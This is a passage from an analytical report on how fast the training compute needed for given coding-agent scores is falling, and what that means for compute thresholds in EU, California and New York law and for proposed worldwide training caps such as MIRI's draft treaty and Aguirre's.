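Counting the teacher model's training compute changes the results more than any other correction. Qwen3-Coder-Next alone took a hundredth of the compute Epoch AI estimates for Claude Sonnet 4, but together with its teacher it took a sixth, about 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Measured up to December 2026, the compute needed to score 70 percent would then fall about 3-fold a year instead of 20-fold. When the teacher is the frontier model, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet was for SWE-smith's agent, there can be no fall, because teacher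 and student together always take more compute than the teacher alone.

A student's compute count should include all of the teacher's training compute only if the developer trained the teacher just for that student. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) compared distillation with ordinary training, using models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. The students learned from the probabilities that the teacher gave to every possible next token, which carry more information than the text alone. If the teacher already existed or had other uses, distillation took less compute than ordinary training, up to a limit that rose with the size of the student. If the developer had to train a teacher for a single student, ordinary training was better.

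DistilBERT, an early distilled model that Epoch AI uses as an example, kept 97 percent of the ability of its teacher, BERT, with 3 percent of BERT's training compute. The 3 percent figure assumes the developer already has BERT. A developer who has to train BERT first uses 103 percent in total.

Synthetic data can also take a noticeable amount of compute. Reading or writing a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, a third of the cost of training on it. For Alibaba's large model to read a trillion tokens of web pages and write a clean version of the same length would take

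2 × (35 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

Alibaba does not give the number of rewritten tokens, so the true figure could be several times higher or lower.

Reinforcement learning used a small share of the training compute in the two projects with usable data. For CWM, the table adds a third to the compute for updating the model, to cover generating the attempts it learned from. Counting the attempts Meta discarded would add more. Reinforcement learning's share has probably grown since 2025, but Alibaba gives no figure for its 2026 models, and frontier developers don't publish theirs.

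Leaving out some compute overstates the yearly fall only if the omitted part is a larger share of the later model's compute than of the earlier one's. For example, if reinforcement learning had doubled CWM's compute and added nothing to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, the fall between them would be 7-fold instead of 14-fold, and the yearly rate about 8.5-fold instead of 18-fold.

The compute spent on failed runs is the hardest to estimate. Together AI's team abandoned one trial after 100 rounds, half the length of its final run, but few developers report even that much. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) adds up the compute used for the experiments in the papers that introduced well-known methods. The totals are 4 × 10^19 FLOP for the Transformer and 6 × 10^20 for FlashAttention, a faster way of computing attention. Both totals are tiny compared with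 a modern training run, but they leave out everything the researchers tried and did not publish. Those experiments would not count toward a cap on the size of single runs.

The reasoning a model does when it is used takes little compute per task but can still change its score a lot. On the discussion page for Qwen's Qwen3.8-27B, one user complained that the company had made maximum reasoning the default without announcing it, and that the model card shows the higher scores but omits the extra time and tokens. Others replied that the model was simply better, and that the comparison was fair because Claude Opus 4.6 had also run at maximum effort.

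The scores are real, and anyone who downloads the model can get them by letting it run longer. But they do not show how much of the improvement over Qwen3.6-27B came from training. Raising gpt-oss-20b from its lowest to its highest reasoning setting, for example, added 23 points without any further training.

The extra reasoning adds little to the total compute for any one user. On SWE-rebench, Qwen3-Coder-Next used 8.1 million tokens per problem, which takes about 5 × 10^16 FLOP even if the model processes every token from scratch. It would have to attempt about ten million problems to use as much compute as its training did.

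### Whether distilled models belong in the data

Ho, Denain and colleagues left distilled models out of the main analysis of their 38-benchmark scale because they wanted to know how capability depends on compute in the final training run. A model trained with a teacher or a large stock of synthetic data also benefits from compute used outside that run. They acknowledge that outsiders often can't tell whether a model is distilled. Their results were similar when they included the distilled models.

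Scher kept distilled models in the study of catch-up progress. Scher argues that a measure of catch-up should include the benefit of using existing models to train later ones, because developers will do this by default, whether by copying outputs, generating data or having the models do research. Scher allows for exceptions. For example, Anthropic reportedly cut off OpenAI employees' access to Claude.

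The two studies measure different things. An estimate of how soon a small run will match today's best model should count distilled models, because today's best models already exist and people will distill from them. Distilled models should be left out when estimating how fast methods improve without help from larger models. The choice matters more under a cap, because a cap would stop the supply of new and larger teacher models. A commenter on Scher's post suggested that if distillation that takes little compute explains much of the fall, the implications for governance are less dire, since someone has to train the large model first.

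### The argument that a cap would slow the fall

The entire fall in the coding record happened while companies were free to train ever larger models. A worldwide cap would end that freedom. The argument that it would also slow the fall rests on four premises: small models depend on larger ones for training data, frontier developers show what is possible and how to do it, many improvements help only in large runs, and researchers need large experiments to find new improvements.

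The premise about training data fits most of the record. SWE-Gym, SWE-smith and Qwen3-Coder-Next all used sessions from a larger model, and those sessions improved as the largest models did. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* proposes that distillation is the main reason the cost of running a model of fixed quality has fallen threefold a year, because as the largest models improve, the small models distilled from them pass scores that used to require a larger one.

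A cap would not remove the models that already exist. A government could order a company to switch off a closed model, but nobody can recall weights people have already downloaded. The best open models are only about four months behind the frontier on general ability and, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, 6 to 7 months behind in cybersecurity. If a cap came into force now, developers would still have teacher models about as good as the best closed models of mid-2026.

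How much those teachers would help depends on whether they already have the ability that the cap is meant to contain. If they do, small developers can copy it, and the fall could continue for some time. Otherwise, developers have to train models that outperform their teachers, which is possible. Some of the students that Busbridge and colleagues trained did better than their teachers, and reinforcement learning raised DeepSWE-Preview's score from 23 to 42 percent with no sessions from a stronger model. But Alibaba had already trained the underlying model, and nobody has shown that such gains continue for years without stronger teachers.

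Distillation from a fixed set of teachers can also help only so much. In the experiments by Busbridge and colleagues, it never gave a better result than ordinary training once both had enough data and compute, though it needed less of them to reach a given result. They also found that a stronger teacher can produce a worse student, because a small model can't learn well from a teacher too far ahead of it. Losing access to ever stronger teachers may therefore matter less for the smallest models than it seems.

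The premise about frontier developers showing others what works is weaker. Under a cap, people would still know that a model scored 77 percent on SWE-bench Verified, and the methods behind CWM would still be public. The cap would only prevent new demonstrations. Secrecy could slow small developers even without a cap. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), a paper on how small developers catch up, assumes that everyone benefits from better methods. It concedes that progress for small models could slow substantially if the best methods stayed inside companies, but argues that they would still catch up in the long run as long as some progress is shared.

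### What happened when companies restricted their teachers

Events in late 2026 partly test how much small and open developers depend on closed teacher models. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (17 November 2026) describes Chinese developers' growing use of distillation from American models and suggests that this could undercut American restrictions on chip sales.

By then American companies had begun to respond. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic reported in October that it had found industrial-scale attempts to distil its Claude models through requests meant to extract their reasoning. Anthropic then stopped users from editing conversation history, a way of extracting reasoning in a form that is easy to train on. It also separated its models more strictly from each other. As of October, the American government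 had not put any of the Chinese developers on its trade blacklist for distillation.

The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (26 November 2026) reports that safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic and new American rules on overseas data centres were delaying large Chinese models, including Z.AI's GLM-5.5. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* also describes pressure on Chinese firms' access to chips and model outputs.

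The delays suggest that access to teachers matters, but they do not show how much, because the safeguards and the data-centre rules came within weeks of each other and affected the same companies. The only available figure concerns computing power. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing access. That forecast is about large models, and none of the reports covers the small models that would matter most under a cap. Two months is also too short to see an effect on small models.

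The safeguards also don't stop developers from using other teacher models. Meta trained CWM on sessions from open models, and Alibaba used its own 480-billion-parameter model to teach Qwen3-Coder-Next. A worldwide cap would restrict developers more than any company's safeguards, because it would also stop them from training larger open teachers.

### Improvements that need large runs

The best evidence that some improvements depend on scale comes from Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained Transformers and LSTMs at several sizes and measured how well each predicted text. For each loss a Transformer reached, they worked out how much compute an LSTM would need for the same result. This gave the 6.3-fold advantage at 10^15 FLOP and the 26-fold advantage at 3 × 10^16 that Epoch AI cites. (A revised version of the paper raises the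 first figure to 7.9.)

The gain grows because the two designs improve at different speeds. Part of the loss is randomness in the text that no model can predict. In the experiments, the rest fell in proportion to C^-0.093 for Transformers and C^-0.067 for LSTMs, where C is the training compute. If both reach the same loss, the Transformer's advantage is proportional to

C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) = C^0.39,

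with C now the Transformer's compute. Ten times the compute therefore makes the advantage 2.4 times as large, and 30 times the compute makes it 3.7 times as large, close to the measured step from 6.3 to 26.

Because of this, progress can look continuous even when nothing new is being invented. If researchers had invented nothing after the Transformer and companies had only trained larger ones, the newest model would still have looked more efficient each year compared with an LSTM. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated a total gain of 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues can account for 6,930-fold in the first version of their paper and 3,360-fold in the revised one. Most of that comes from the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and training data, both of which matter more in larger runs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*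 (2026) calculates that only about 2.6-fold of the 6,930-fold gain is independent of scale.

Most of the other changes added little. When the researchers removed four later refinements to the Transformer, they found that the four together had raised efficiency 1.3-fold, less than the 3.4-fold gain implied by their separate effects.

If this pattern holds, a cap would work better than the usual estimates suggest. Forethought's essay *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) calculates that efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, with training runs growing as they actually did. That is 3.3-fold a year, or a doubling about every 7 months. If every run had been held at 10^18 FLOP, efficiency would have risen 155-fold, which is 1.9-fold a year, or a doubling about every 13 months. Nearly all of that slower growth comes from the original switch to Transformers.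 *The Closing Window* (2026) assumes instead that required compute will keep falling between 3-fold and 60-fold a year, and concludes that governments would have to keep lowering their thresholds.

The evidence for scale-dependence has serious gaps. The largest models in the experiments had about 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI notes that the researchers extended lines measured below 10^18 FLOP as far as 10^23. Over that distance, small errors in the slopes become large errors in the estimated gain. The revised paper puts the total gain at 3,360-fold, but changing the difference between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction gives a range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even when the curve is fixed to the measured results at 10^16 FLOP. The LSTM might also do better with more tuning, since few researchers have tried to scale one up.

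The result is also less relevant to coding agents than it first appears. Every model of known design in the coding record is a Transformer, so the switch from LSTMs explains none of the fall since 2024. Gundlach and colleagues measured text prediction and did not study reinforcement learning, which raised several coding scores. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning probably depends on scale, because a model that never succeeds at a task has nothing to reinforce, but it admits there is no conclusive evidence.

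Gundlach and colleagues treat the mixture-of-experts design as a constant 2-fold gain in compute efficiency. Forethought cites two other studies in which the gain rises with compute. One found a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP. Either gain would be available below a cap of 10^24 FLOP. The cap would stop such gains from growing further, but small developers would keep the gains they already have.

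### Better data as the rival explanation

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from better training data. He says there have been few important new algorithms in recent years apart from reinforcement learning and mid-training, both of which depend heavily on the data.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of model design and training text, using a published design and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At a budget of 10^19 FLOP, improvements in data over those years reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and improvements in model design reduced it 3.7-fold. Changing both together reduced it about 1.57-fold a year.

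Data and scale can both be part of the explanation. Gundlach and colleagues held the data fixed, so their experiments could not detect gains from better data, while Patel and Han ran models too small to show most gains from scale. Epoch AI thinks both matter, but that improved data explains the past year or so better than scale does, when capabilities rose without much growth in training compute. Coding results are consistent with this view. Dense models of around 30 billion parameters gained 57 points while their compute stayed roughly constant, and the projects behind those gains put much of their effort into collecting tasks and sessions.

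If data is the main cause, a cap would slow the fall less, because collecting and filtering text does not require a training run of 10^25 FLOP. Filtering may even help small models most. Patel and Han suggest that a small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, whereas a very large one can absorb almost anything. But their text collections are mostly different selections from the same crawl of the web, and the gains from selecting again are limited. New data for coding agents comes increasingly from other models, so it also depends on the supply of teacher models.

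### Whether researchers would still find improvements

A cap might also make new methods harder to find. Gundlach and colleagues warn that researchers who cannot run large experiments may discard an improvement that helps only at large scale, because it can look unimpressive in a small experiment.

Barnett added up the compute used to discover 36 methods in the pretraining of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, counting the experiments in the original papers. Researchers limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100 chips, could have discovered about half of them. Nine took almost no compute, because they do the same mathematics more efficiently and can be tested without a full training run. The Transformer, the best example of a method that improves with scale, took 4 × 10^19 FLOP, or 1/25,000 of what a cap of 10^24 FLOP would allow in a single run.

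Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow research dramatically. His limits apply to a research group's total compute across all experiments, so a cap on single runs would restrict research even less. But he could not count failed experiments or later work confirming a method at larger scale. The compute used for a typical new method has also grown about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median for methods that need more than negligible compute would reach 10^24 FLOP by 2028, and a cap at that level might begin to slow research.

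Companies can now improve their models by training larger ones or by finding better methods. A cap would leave only the second option, and Barnett thinks researchers might turn to methods that are cheap to develop and suit small models. The compute needed for a given score could then fall faster for training runs of the size the cap permits.

AI systems could do some of that research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when progress would keep accelerating by itself, without growth in human labour or training compute. They roughly calculate that for this to happen, each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate that each point has added about 9 percent since coding agents appeared, and say the figure has been rising. Below 15 percent, AI assistance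 can still speed up research for a time, but progress under a fixed cap would not keep accelerating by itself.

The evidence suggests that a worldwide cap would slow the fall without stopping it. The slowdown might be hard to see in the first year or two, because developers would still be learning from existing teacher models and applying already-published methods. After that, a fall of 2-fold to 5-fold a year is more plausible than the central estimate of 12-fold from the uncapped record. The lower end is close to the rates found at constant compute by Forethought and by Patel and Han. The upper end matches the fall among small open models, which could learn from frontier models throughout.

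## How long a fixed cap would keep a given coding ability out of reach

Suppose an ability first appears in a model that took C FLOP to train, and a law forbids training runs above K FLOP. If the compute needed falls r-fold a year, it is C/r^t after t years. A legal run can produce the ability once C/r^T = K, so the protective period is

T = ln(C/K) / ln(r) years.

For example, Epoch AI estimates that training Claude Sonnet 4 took 5 × 10^25 FLOP, 50 times a cap of 10^24 FLOP. The cap would keep its abilities out of reach for 3.6 years if the compute needed fell 3-fold a year, but for just under one year if it fell 60-fold a year.

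| Yearly fall in required compute | First model took 5 times the cap | 50 times the cap | 500 times the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2.3 years | 5.6 years | 9.0 years |
| 3-fold | 1.5 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| 5-fold | 1.0 | 2.4 | 3.9 |
| 10-fold | 0.7 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 12-fold | 0.6 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 20-fold | 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| 60-fold | 0.4 | 0.96 | 1.5 |

The middle estimate from the coding record is that the training compute needed for a given score falls about 12-fold a year. Once a worldwide cap has been in force for a while, a fall of 2-fold to 5-fold a year is more plausible.

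T depends on the logarithm of C/K, so even a much lower cap extends the protective period only modestly. A cap ten times lower adds 2.1 years if the compute needed falls 3-fold a year, but only 11 months if it falls 12-fold. For the same reason, errors in the estimate of C have a limited effect on T. If the first model took three times as much compute as analysts think, the protective period is about five months longer at the 12-fold rate.

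By the same formula, a legal run at the cap after t years can achieve what would have taken K × r^t FLOP with the old methods. If the compute needed falls 10-fold a year, that is 100 times the cap after two years.

The period starts when the ability first appears, even if no law exists yet. According to *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, the EU's AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to entry into force. If the training compute needed fell 12-fold a year, a 50-fold margin would run out long before a law that slow applied. A cap gives no protection at any level if anyone can already download a model with the ability.

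### The formula against the record

The coding record shows how long it took for a model trained with less than 10^24 FLOP to reach each score on SWE-bench Verified.

| Score | First model's compute as a multiple of 10^24 | Period by the formula, at 12-fold a year | Model under 10^24 FLOP | Period in the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 36 | 1.4 years | gpt-oss-20b | 0.8 years |
| 62% | 34 | 1.4 years | Qwen3-Coder-Next | 0.9 years |
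| 70% | 50 | 1.6 years | Qwen3-Coder-Next | 0.7 years |

The actual periods were eight to eleven months, roughly half what the formula gives. The 12-fold rate is an average over about two years, and much of the fall in required compute came early, when developers made one-off savings such as switching to a mixture of experts.

A better estimate takes the one-off saving out first. If it divides the requirement by a, and the continuing decline is s-fold a year, then

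T = ln(C/(a × K)) / ln(s).

If the margin is 50-fold and the compute needed keeps falling 5-fold a year, the cap keeps the ability out of reach for 1.7 years after a threefold saving and for one year after a tenfold saving. At 2-fold a year, those times are 4.1 and 2.3 years.

An enforced cap of 10^24 FLOP might also have kept a given coding ability out of reach for longer than the record suggests, because it would have forbidden the larger Alibaba model used to train Qwen3-Coder-Next.

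### The thresholds in current law

Laws in Europe, California and New York set thresholds for the size of a training run, which determine which developers have extra duties. No law in force in these places forbids a training run because of its size.

According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, EU law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP of cumulative compute has "high impact capabilities" and classifies it as posing systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a model below that threshold based on its capabilities. The law allows developers to train such models, but they may not always be able to sell them. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine companies up to 3 percent of global turnover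 or €15 million.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets a threshold of 10^26 operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other major changes. Developers above the threshold must publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, or pay up to $1 million per violation.

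New York uses the same definition but generally gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The governor signed the amended law on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

### Proposed prohibitions

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed banning the development of AI systems above a level that governments would agree on. Two later proposals suggest specific limits.

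Aguirre would start the cap at 10^27 FLOP, more than any model had used when he wrote. The cap covers all the compute behind a model's output, including the compute for running it. He would also limit how fast a model runs to 10^20 FLOP per second, about the top speed of 100,000 H100 chips. In an appendix to Keep the Future Human, he also counts the compute behind AI-generated training data, unless a person has significantly changed the data. A distilled model's total would therefore include its teacher's compute, so distillation could not bring an ability under the cap. However, inspectors would have to trace where training data came from.

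MIRI's draft treaty is much stricter. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval from inspectors. Models that exist before the treaty could receive at most 10^23 FLOP of further training.

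The table sets these lines beside the best documented coding scores of models that probably fall below them.

| Line (FLOP) | Source | What happens above it | Scores reached below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | MIRI's draft | Approval and monitoring | None in the record |
| 10^24 | MIRI's draft | Ban | Qwen3-Coder-Next: about 71% on SWE-bench Verified, 39 to 43% on SWE-bench Pro |
| 10^25 | EU | Duties | Qwen3.6-27B: 77% on Verified. Qwen3.8-27B: 62% on Pro with corrected tasks, 73% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
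| 10^26 | California and New York | Duties | The same models, and GPT-5: 75% on Verified |
| 10^27 | Aguirre | Ban | Every model in the record with a compute estimate |

The two 27-billion-parameter models may belong one row lower, because estimates of their training compute go up to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Nobody outside the companies can say which compute thresholds the newest closed models, such as Claude Opus 5, exceed.

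A ban on training above California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP would not have kept a score of 72 percent out of reach. Claude Opus 4 probably exceeded that limit, but Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day, reached the same score with an estimated half of it.

Scher and colleagues set the cap at 10^24 FLOP partly as a buffer against better methods. In August 2025, the cap was slightly below the compute used to train models near the state of the art, such as DeepSeek-V3, and they did not expect models trained with less compute than the cap to be dangerous. Six months later, a model trained with less than that scored 71 percent on SWE-bench Verified.

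The draft's limit on further training would also leave room for most of the known ways to turn an open model into a coding agent. SWE-smith's fine-tuning took too little compute even to need approval, and DeepSWE-Preview's reinforcement learning took at most a third of the limit. Alibaba's mid-training of Qwen3-Coder-Next, on an assumed 2 to 10 trillion tokens, took

6 × (3 × 10^9) × (2 to 10 × 10^12) = 3.6 × 10^22 to 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP,

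so it might have fit under the limit as well. Inspectors could still refuse permission for any run above 10^22.

### Lowering the cap on a schedule

A cap can keep an ability out of reach indefinitely if it falls as fast as the compute requirement. Starting from K0, the schedule is

K(t) = K0 / r^t,

which keeps the ratio between the requirement and the cap at C/K0. At 12-fold a year, legislators would have to cut the cap by 19 percent every month. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would be 8.3 × 10^22 after one year and 6.9 × 10^21 after two.

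A slower schedule still helps. If the cap falls q-fold a year and the requirement falls r-fold, the protective period becomes

T = ln(C/K0) / ln(r/q).

If a coding ability initially requires 50 times as much training compute as a cap allows, and that requirement falls 12-fold a year, a fixed cap keeps the ability out of reach for 1.6 years. Lowering the cap 3-fold a year extends this to 2.8 years. If the requirement falls only 5-fold a year, the fixed cap lasts 2.4 years and the falling cap lasts 7.7 years.

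The main drawback of a steep schedule is that it would soon prohibit harmless work. After three years of 12-fold annual cuts, the cap would be 5.8 × 10^20 FLOP, the training compute of a research model with 0.6 billion parameters. The 12-fold rate describes only the first two years after a score is reached, so a schedule that still used it in the third year would probably be far too strict. But legislators who choose a gentler schedule risk letting the ability through, and the evidence leaves the rate uncertain by a factor of several.

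Enforcement also gets harder, though small unmonitored clusters are not much of a threat at first. MIRI's draft requires monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s can perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week, which assumes they run near top speed. At 30 percent of top speed, 10^22 FLOP takes three and a half weeks, and a run of 10^24 FLOP takes more than six years.

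As the required compute falls, smaller clusters can reach the same coding ability. If 16 chips is the right limit today, the equivalent limit would be a single chip after 2.5 years if the requirement falls 3-fold a year, or after about 13 months if it falls 12-fold a year. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and think it would be wrong to do so.

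Better hardware adds to the problem by letting a smaller, cheaper cluster perform the same number of FLOP. Aguirre cites a study in which the cost of a given level of computing performance fell about 30 percent a year. He also cites a 2.5-fold yearly fall in the compute needed for image recognition, and concedes that a limit would not stay useful for very long if the most capable AI systems followed the same trend. At a 2.5-fold yearly fall, a tenfold margin lasts two and a half years.

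### Leaving the level to a technical body

Legislators can avoid guessing the rate in advance by letting experts adjust the cap as evidence comes in. All three existing laws provide for some kind of review. Of the three reviewing bodies, only the European Commission can change the threshold itself, when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and a New York state office must do so from 2028 if it thinks any are needed.

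Such reviews can be slow. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update a threshold dating from 2023, but that it had not committed to doing so. Developers also want to know in advance which rules will apply to them, and frequent changes make that harder.

The reviews may also raise the thresholds, although keeping a given coding ability out of reach would require lowering them. Bertuzzi writes that tens of models were about to cross the EU threshold, which creates pressure to raise it. California's reviewers have to keep the definition of a frontier model focused on models at the frontier, so they will probably recommend a higher threshold as training runs grow. In the law's findings, the legislature acknowledges that models behind the frontier may pose catastrophic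 risks in future, but leaves that problem to later legislation.

MIRI's draft lets the head of its technical body lower the limits immediately in an emergency. The change lapses after 30 days unless the treaty's executive council approves it, and the United States and China could each veto it. Thirty days is fast enough, since required compute falls by a factor of only 1.2 in that time, even at a rate of 12-fold a year. The veto is a bigger weakness than the timing, because a government whose companies would benefit from a higher cap could block the reduction.

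If the compute requirement falls 12-fold a year, a body that reviews the cap once a year has to set it at least 12 times below the current requirement, or the ability will come within reach before the next review. The body also has to know the current requirement, which nobody knows at present. MIRI's draft would help with this, because inspectors would see the code, data and planned compute of every declared run above 10^22 FLOP and could test the resulting models.

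### Restricting research into efficient training

Slowing the decline in required compute would keep any ability beyond a fixed cap out of reach for longer. If required compute fell only 1.5-fold a year, a 50-fold margin would last almost ten years.

MIRI's draft would therefore restrict research that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as research into better AI chips. Work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis would remain legal. Scher and colleagues worry about sudden jumps as well as steady progress. They cite an estimate that the switch to the Transformer cut required compute 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of progress at the usual rate of 3-fold a year. A jump like that could use up most of a cap's margin with little warning. New approaches outside today's machine learning might need far less compute from the start.

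To enforce the restrictions, governments would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills. They compare it to the secrecy rules for nuclear weapons research, though they note that American courts have never settled whether those rules are constitutional. They also admit restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea".

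Much of the progress in the coding record came from collecting tasks and recorded sessions, which would be hard to police in this way because even university groups can do it cheaply. The draft counts data curation and data generation among the methods used to create frontier models, but controlling them would mean watching many small projects as well as the large companies.

AI systems can also do some of the research. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to contribute substantially to creating superintelligence, which made monitoring easier. Coding agents have since made AI research more productive, so a ban on human researchers would no longer be enough. Inspectors would also need to know what existing models are working on, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder than detecting a new training run.

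### Testing ability instead of counting compute

A limit on ability would not weaken as methods improve. Scher and colleagues would prefer one, but point out that nobody can confidently predict, before training a model, what it will be able to do. A test of the finished model comes too late to prevent its creation, and by then the developer has a strong incentive to use it and someone may steal it.

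Testing models during training would avoid part of this problem. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors could ask for copies of an unfinished model and pause the run if they saw worrying abilities, but only for runs they knew about.

Test scores also depend on the set-up. A limit of 50 percent on SWE-bench Pro, for example, would allow GPT-5.4-nano in a plain harness and forbid it in Codex. Developers now try to score as high as possible, but a limit on ability would reward them for scoring low. A regulator would have to run its own tests and work hard to find the best harness and settings.

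Regulators can use tests and compute limits together. The EU presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP are highly capable, but it can also act on test results for models below that line. Aguirre combines his cap with stricter legal liability and a licensing system whose requirements rise with a model's abilities.

### Whether compute is good enough as a measure

Critics of compute thresholds, such as the computer scientist Sara Hooker, argue that compute is a poor measure of what a model can do and that the relationship between the two keeps changing. Coding results support this, since small dense models improved greatly while their training compute stayed about the same.

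A training run of 10^24 FLOP produces a more capable model every year, so a fixed compute cap restricts capability less over time. Scher and colleagues cite the 1974 treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons as a precedent for a numerical limit, but that cap did not weaken in the same way because kilotons measure the power of the explosion itself.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend compute thresholds as a first filter that regulators should keep updating. Compute is easy to measure, and developers can estimate it before training. The threshold only has to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and regulators can then use tests to decide what to do. This works fairly well for new abilities, which tend to appear first in the largest training runs, but badly for abilities that frontier models have had for a year or more.

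Their defence fits the laws in Europe, California and New York better than it fits a cap. If a filter wrongly catches a harmless model, the developer has to write some extra reports, whereas a cap at the same level would stop the model from being trained. Once a dangerous ability needs less compute than the cap allows, there is no second check unless the law also requires tests of smaller models.

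### Whether the largest developers would still get there first

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argue that falling compute requirements are less of a threat to regulation than they seem. Better methods let small developers match abilities that others already have, but they also make the largest runs more productive. If the largest developer uses 100 times as much compute as a small one, it keeps that advantage when both double their efficiency, so it should still discover new abilities first.

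Without a cap, the largest developer reaches a new ability before small developers do, which gives everyone else some warning. The protective-period formula also gives the length of that warning, with C as the largest developer's compute and K as the small developer's. If the largest developer has 100 times the compute and the compute needed falls 12-fold a year, the warning lasts about 1.9 years. Governments can use that time to study the new ability and prepare defences. Software companies could use a frontier model to find and repair security flaws before attackers can train a model that finds them. The one-off savings in the coding record suggest that the real warning is often shorter.

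A cap that binds everyone removes most of this advantage. No company can train above the cap, so no one will have a larger model with an ability that legal runs can't yet produce. At $2 to $4 per H100-hour and 30 percent of top speed, a run of 10^24 FLOP costs about $2 million to $4 million. Many companies and research groups could afford that, and all of them could reach a new ability at about the same time. A developer might still be ahead because of better data or secret methods, but not because of more chips.

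A cap would still delay the ability. Suppose a new ability would have appeared in a run 50 times the size of the cap. If required compute falls 2-fold to 5-fold a year under the cap, the first legal model with the ability appears 2.4 to 5.6 years later than the large run would have produced it. However, governments would lose the early warning that the large run would have given them, unless large models had already shown the ability before the cap took effect.

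If the cap applies to only some countries, developers elsewhere take the lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China stopped together but did not enforce the limit elsewhere, they expect another developer to catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

The level of a worldwide cap also matters. At Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP, a single run at the limit costs about $2 billion to $4 billion, so only a few companies could afford one. Those companies would probably still discover new abilities well before anyone else, much as Pilz, Heim and Brown expect. But a cap that high would not delay abilities that take less than 10^27 FLOP to train, and every coding score in the record with a known compute estimate took less than that. MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP would delay new abilities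 for longer, but more developers could produce them once the delay ended.
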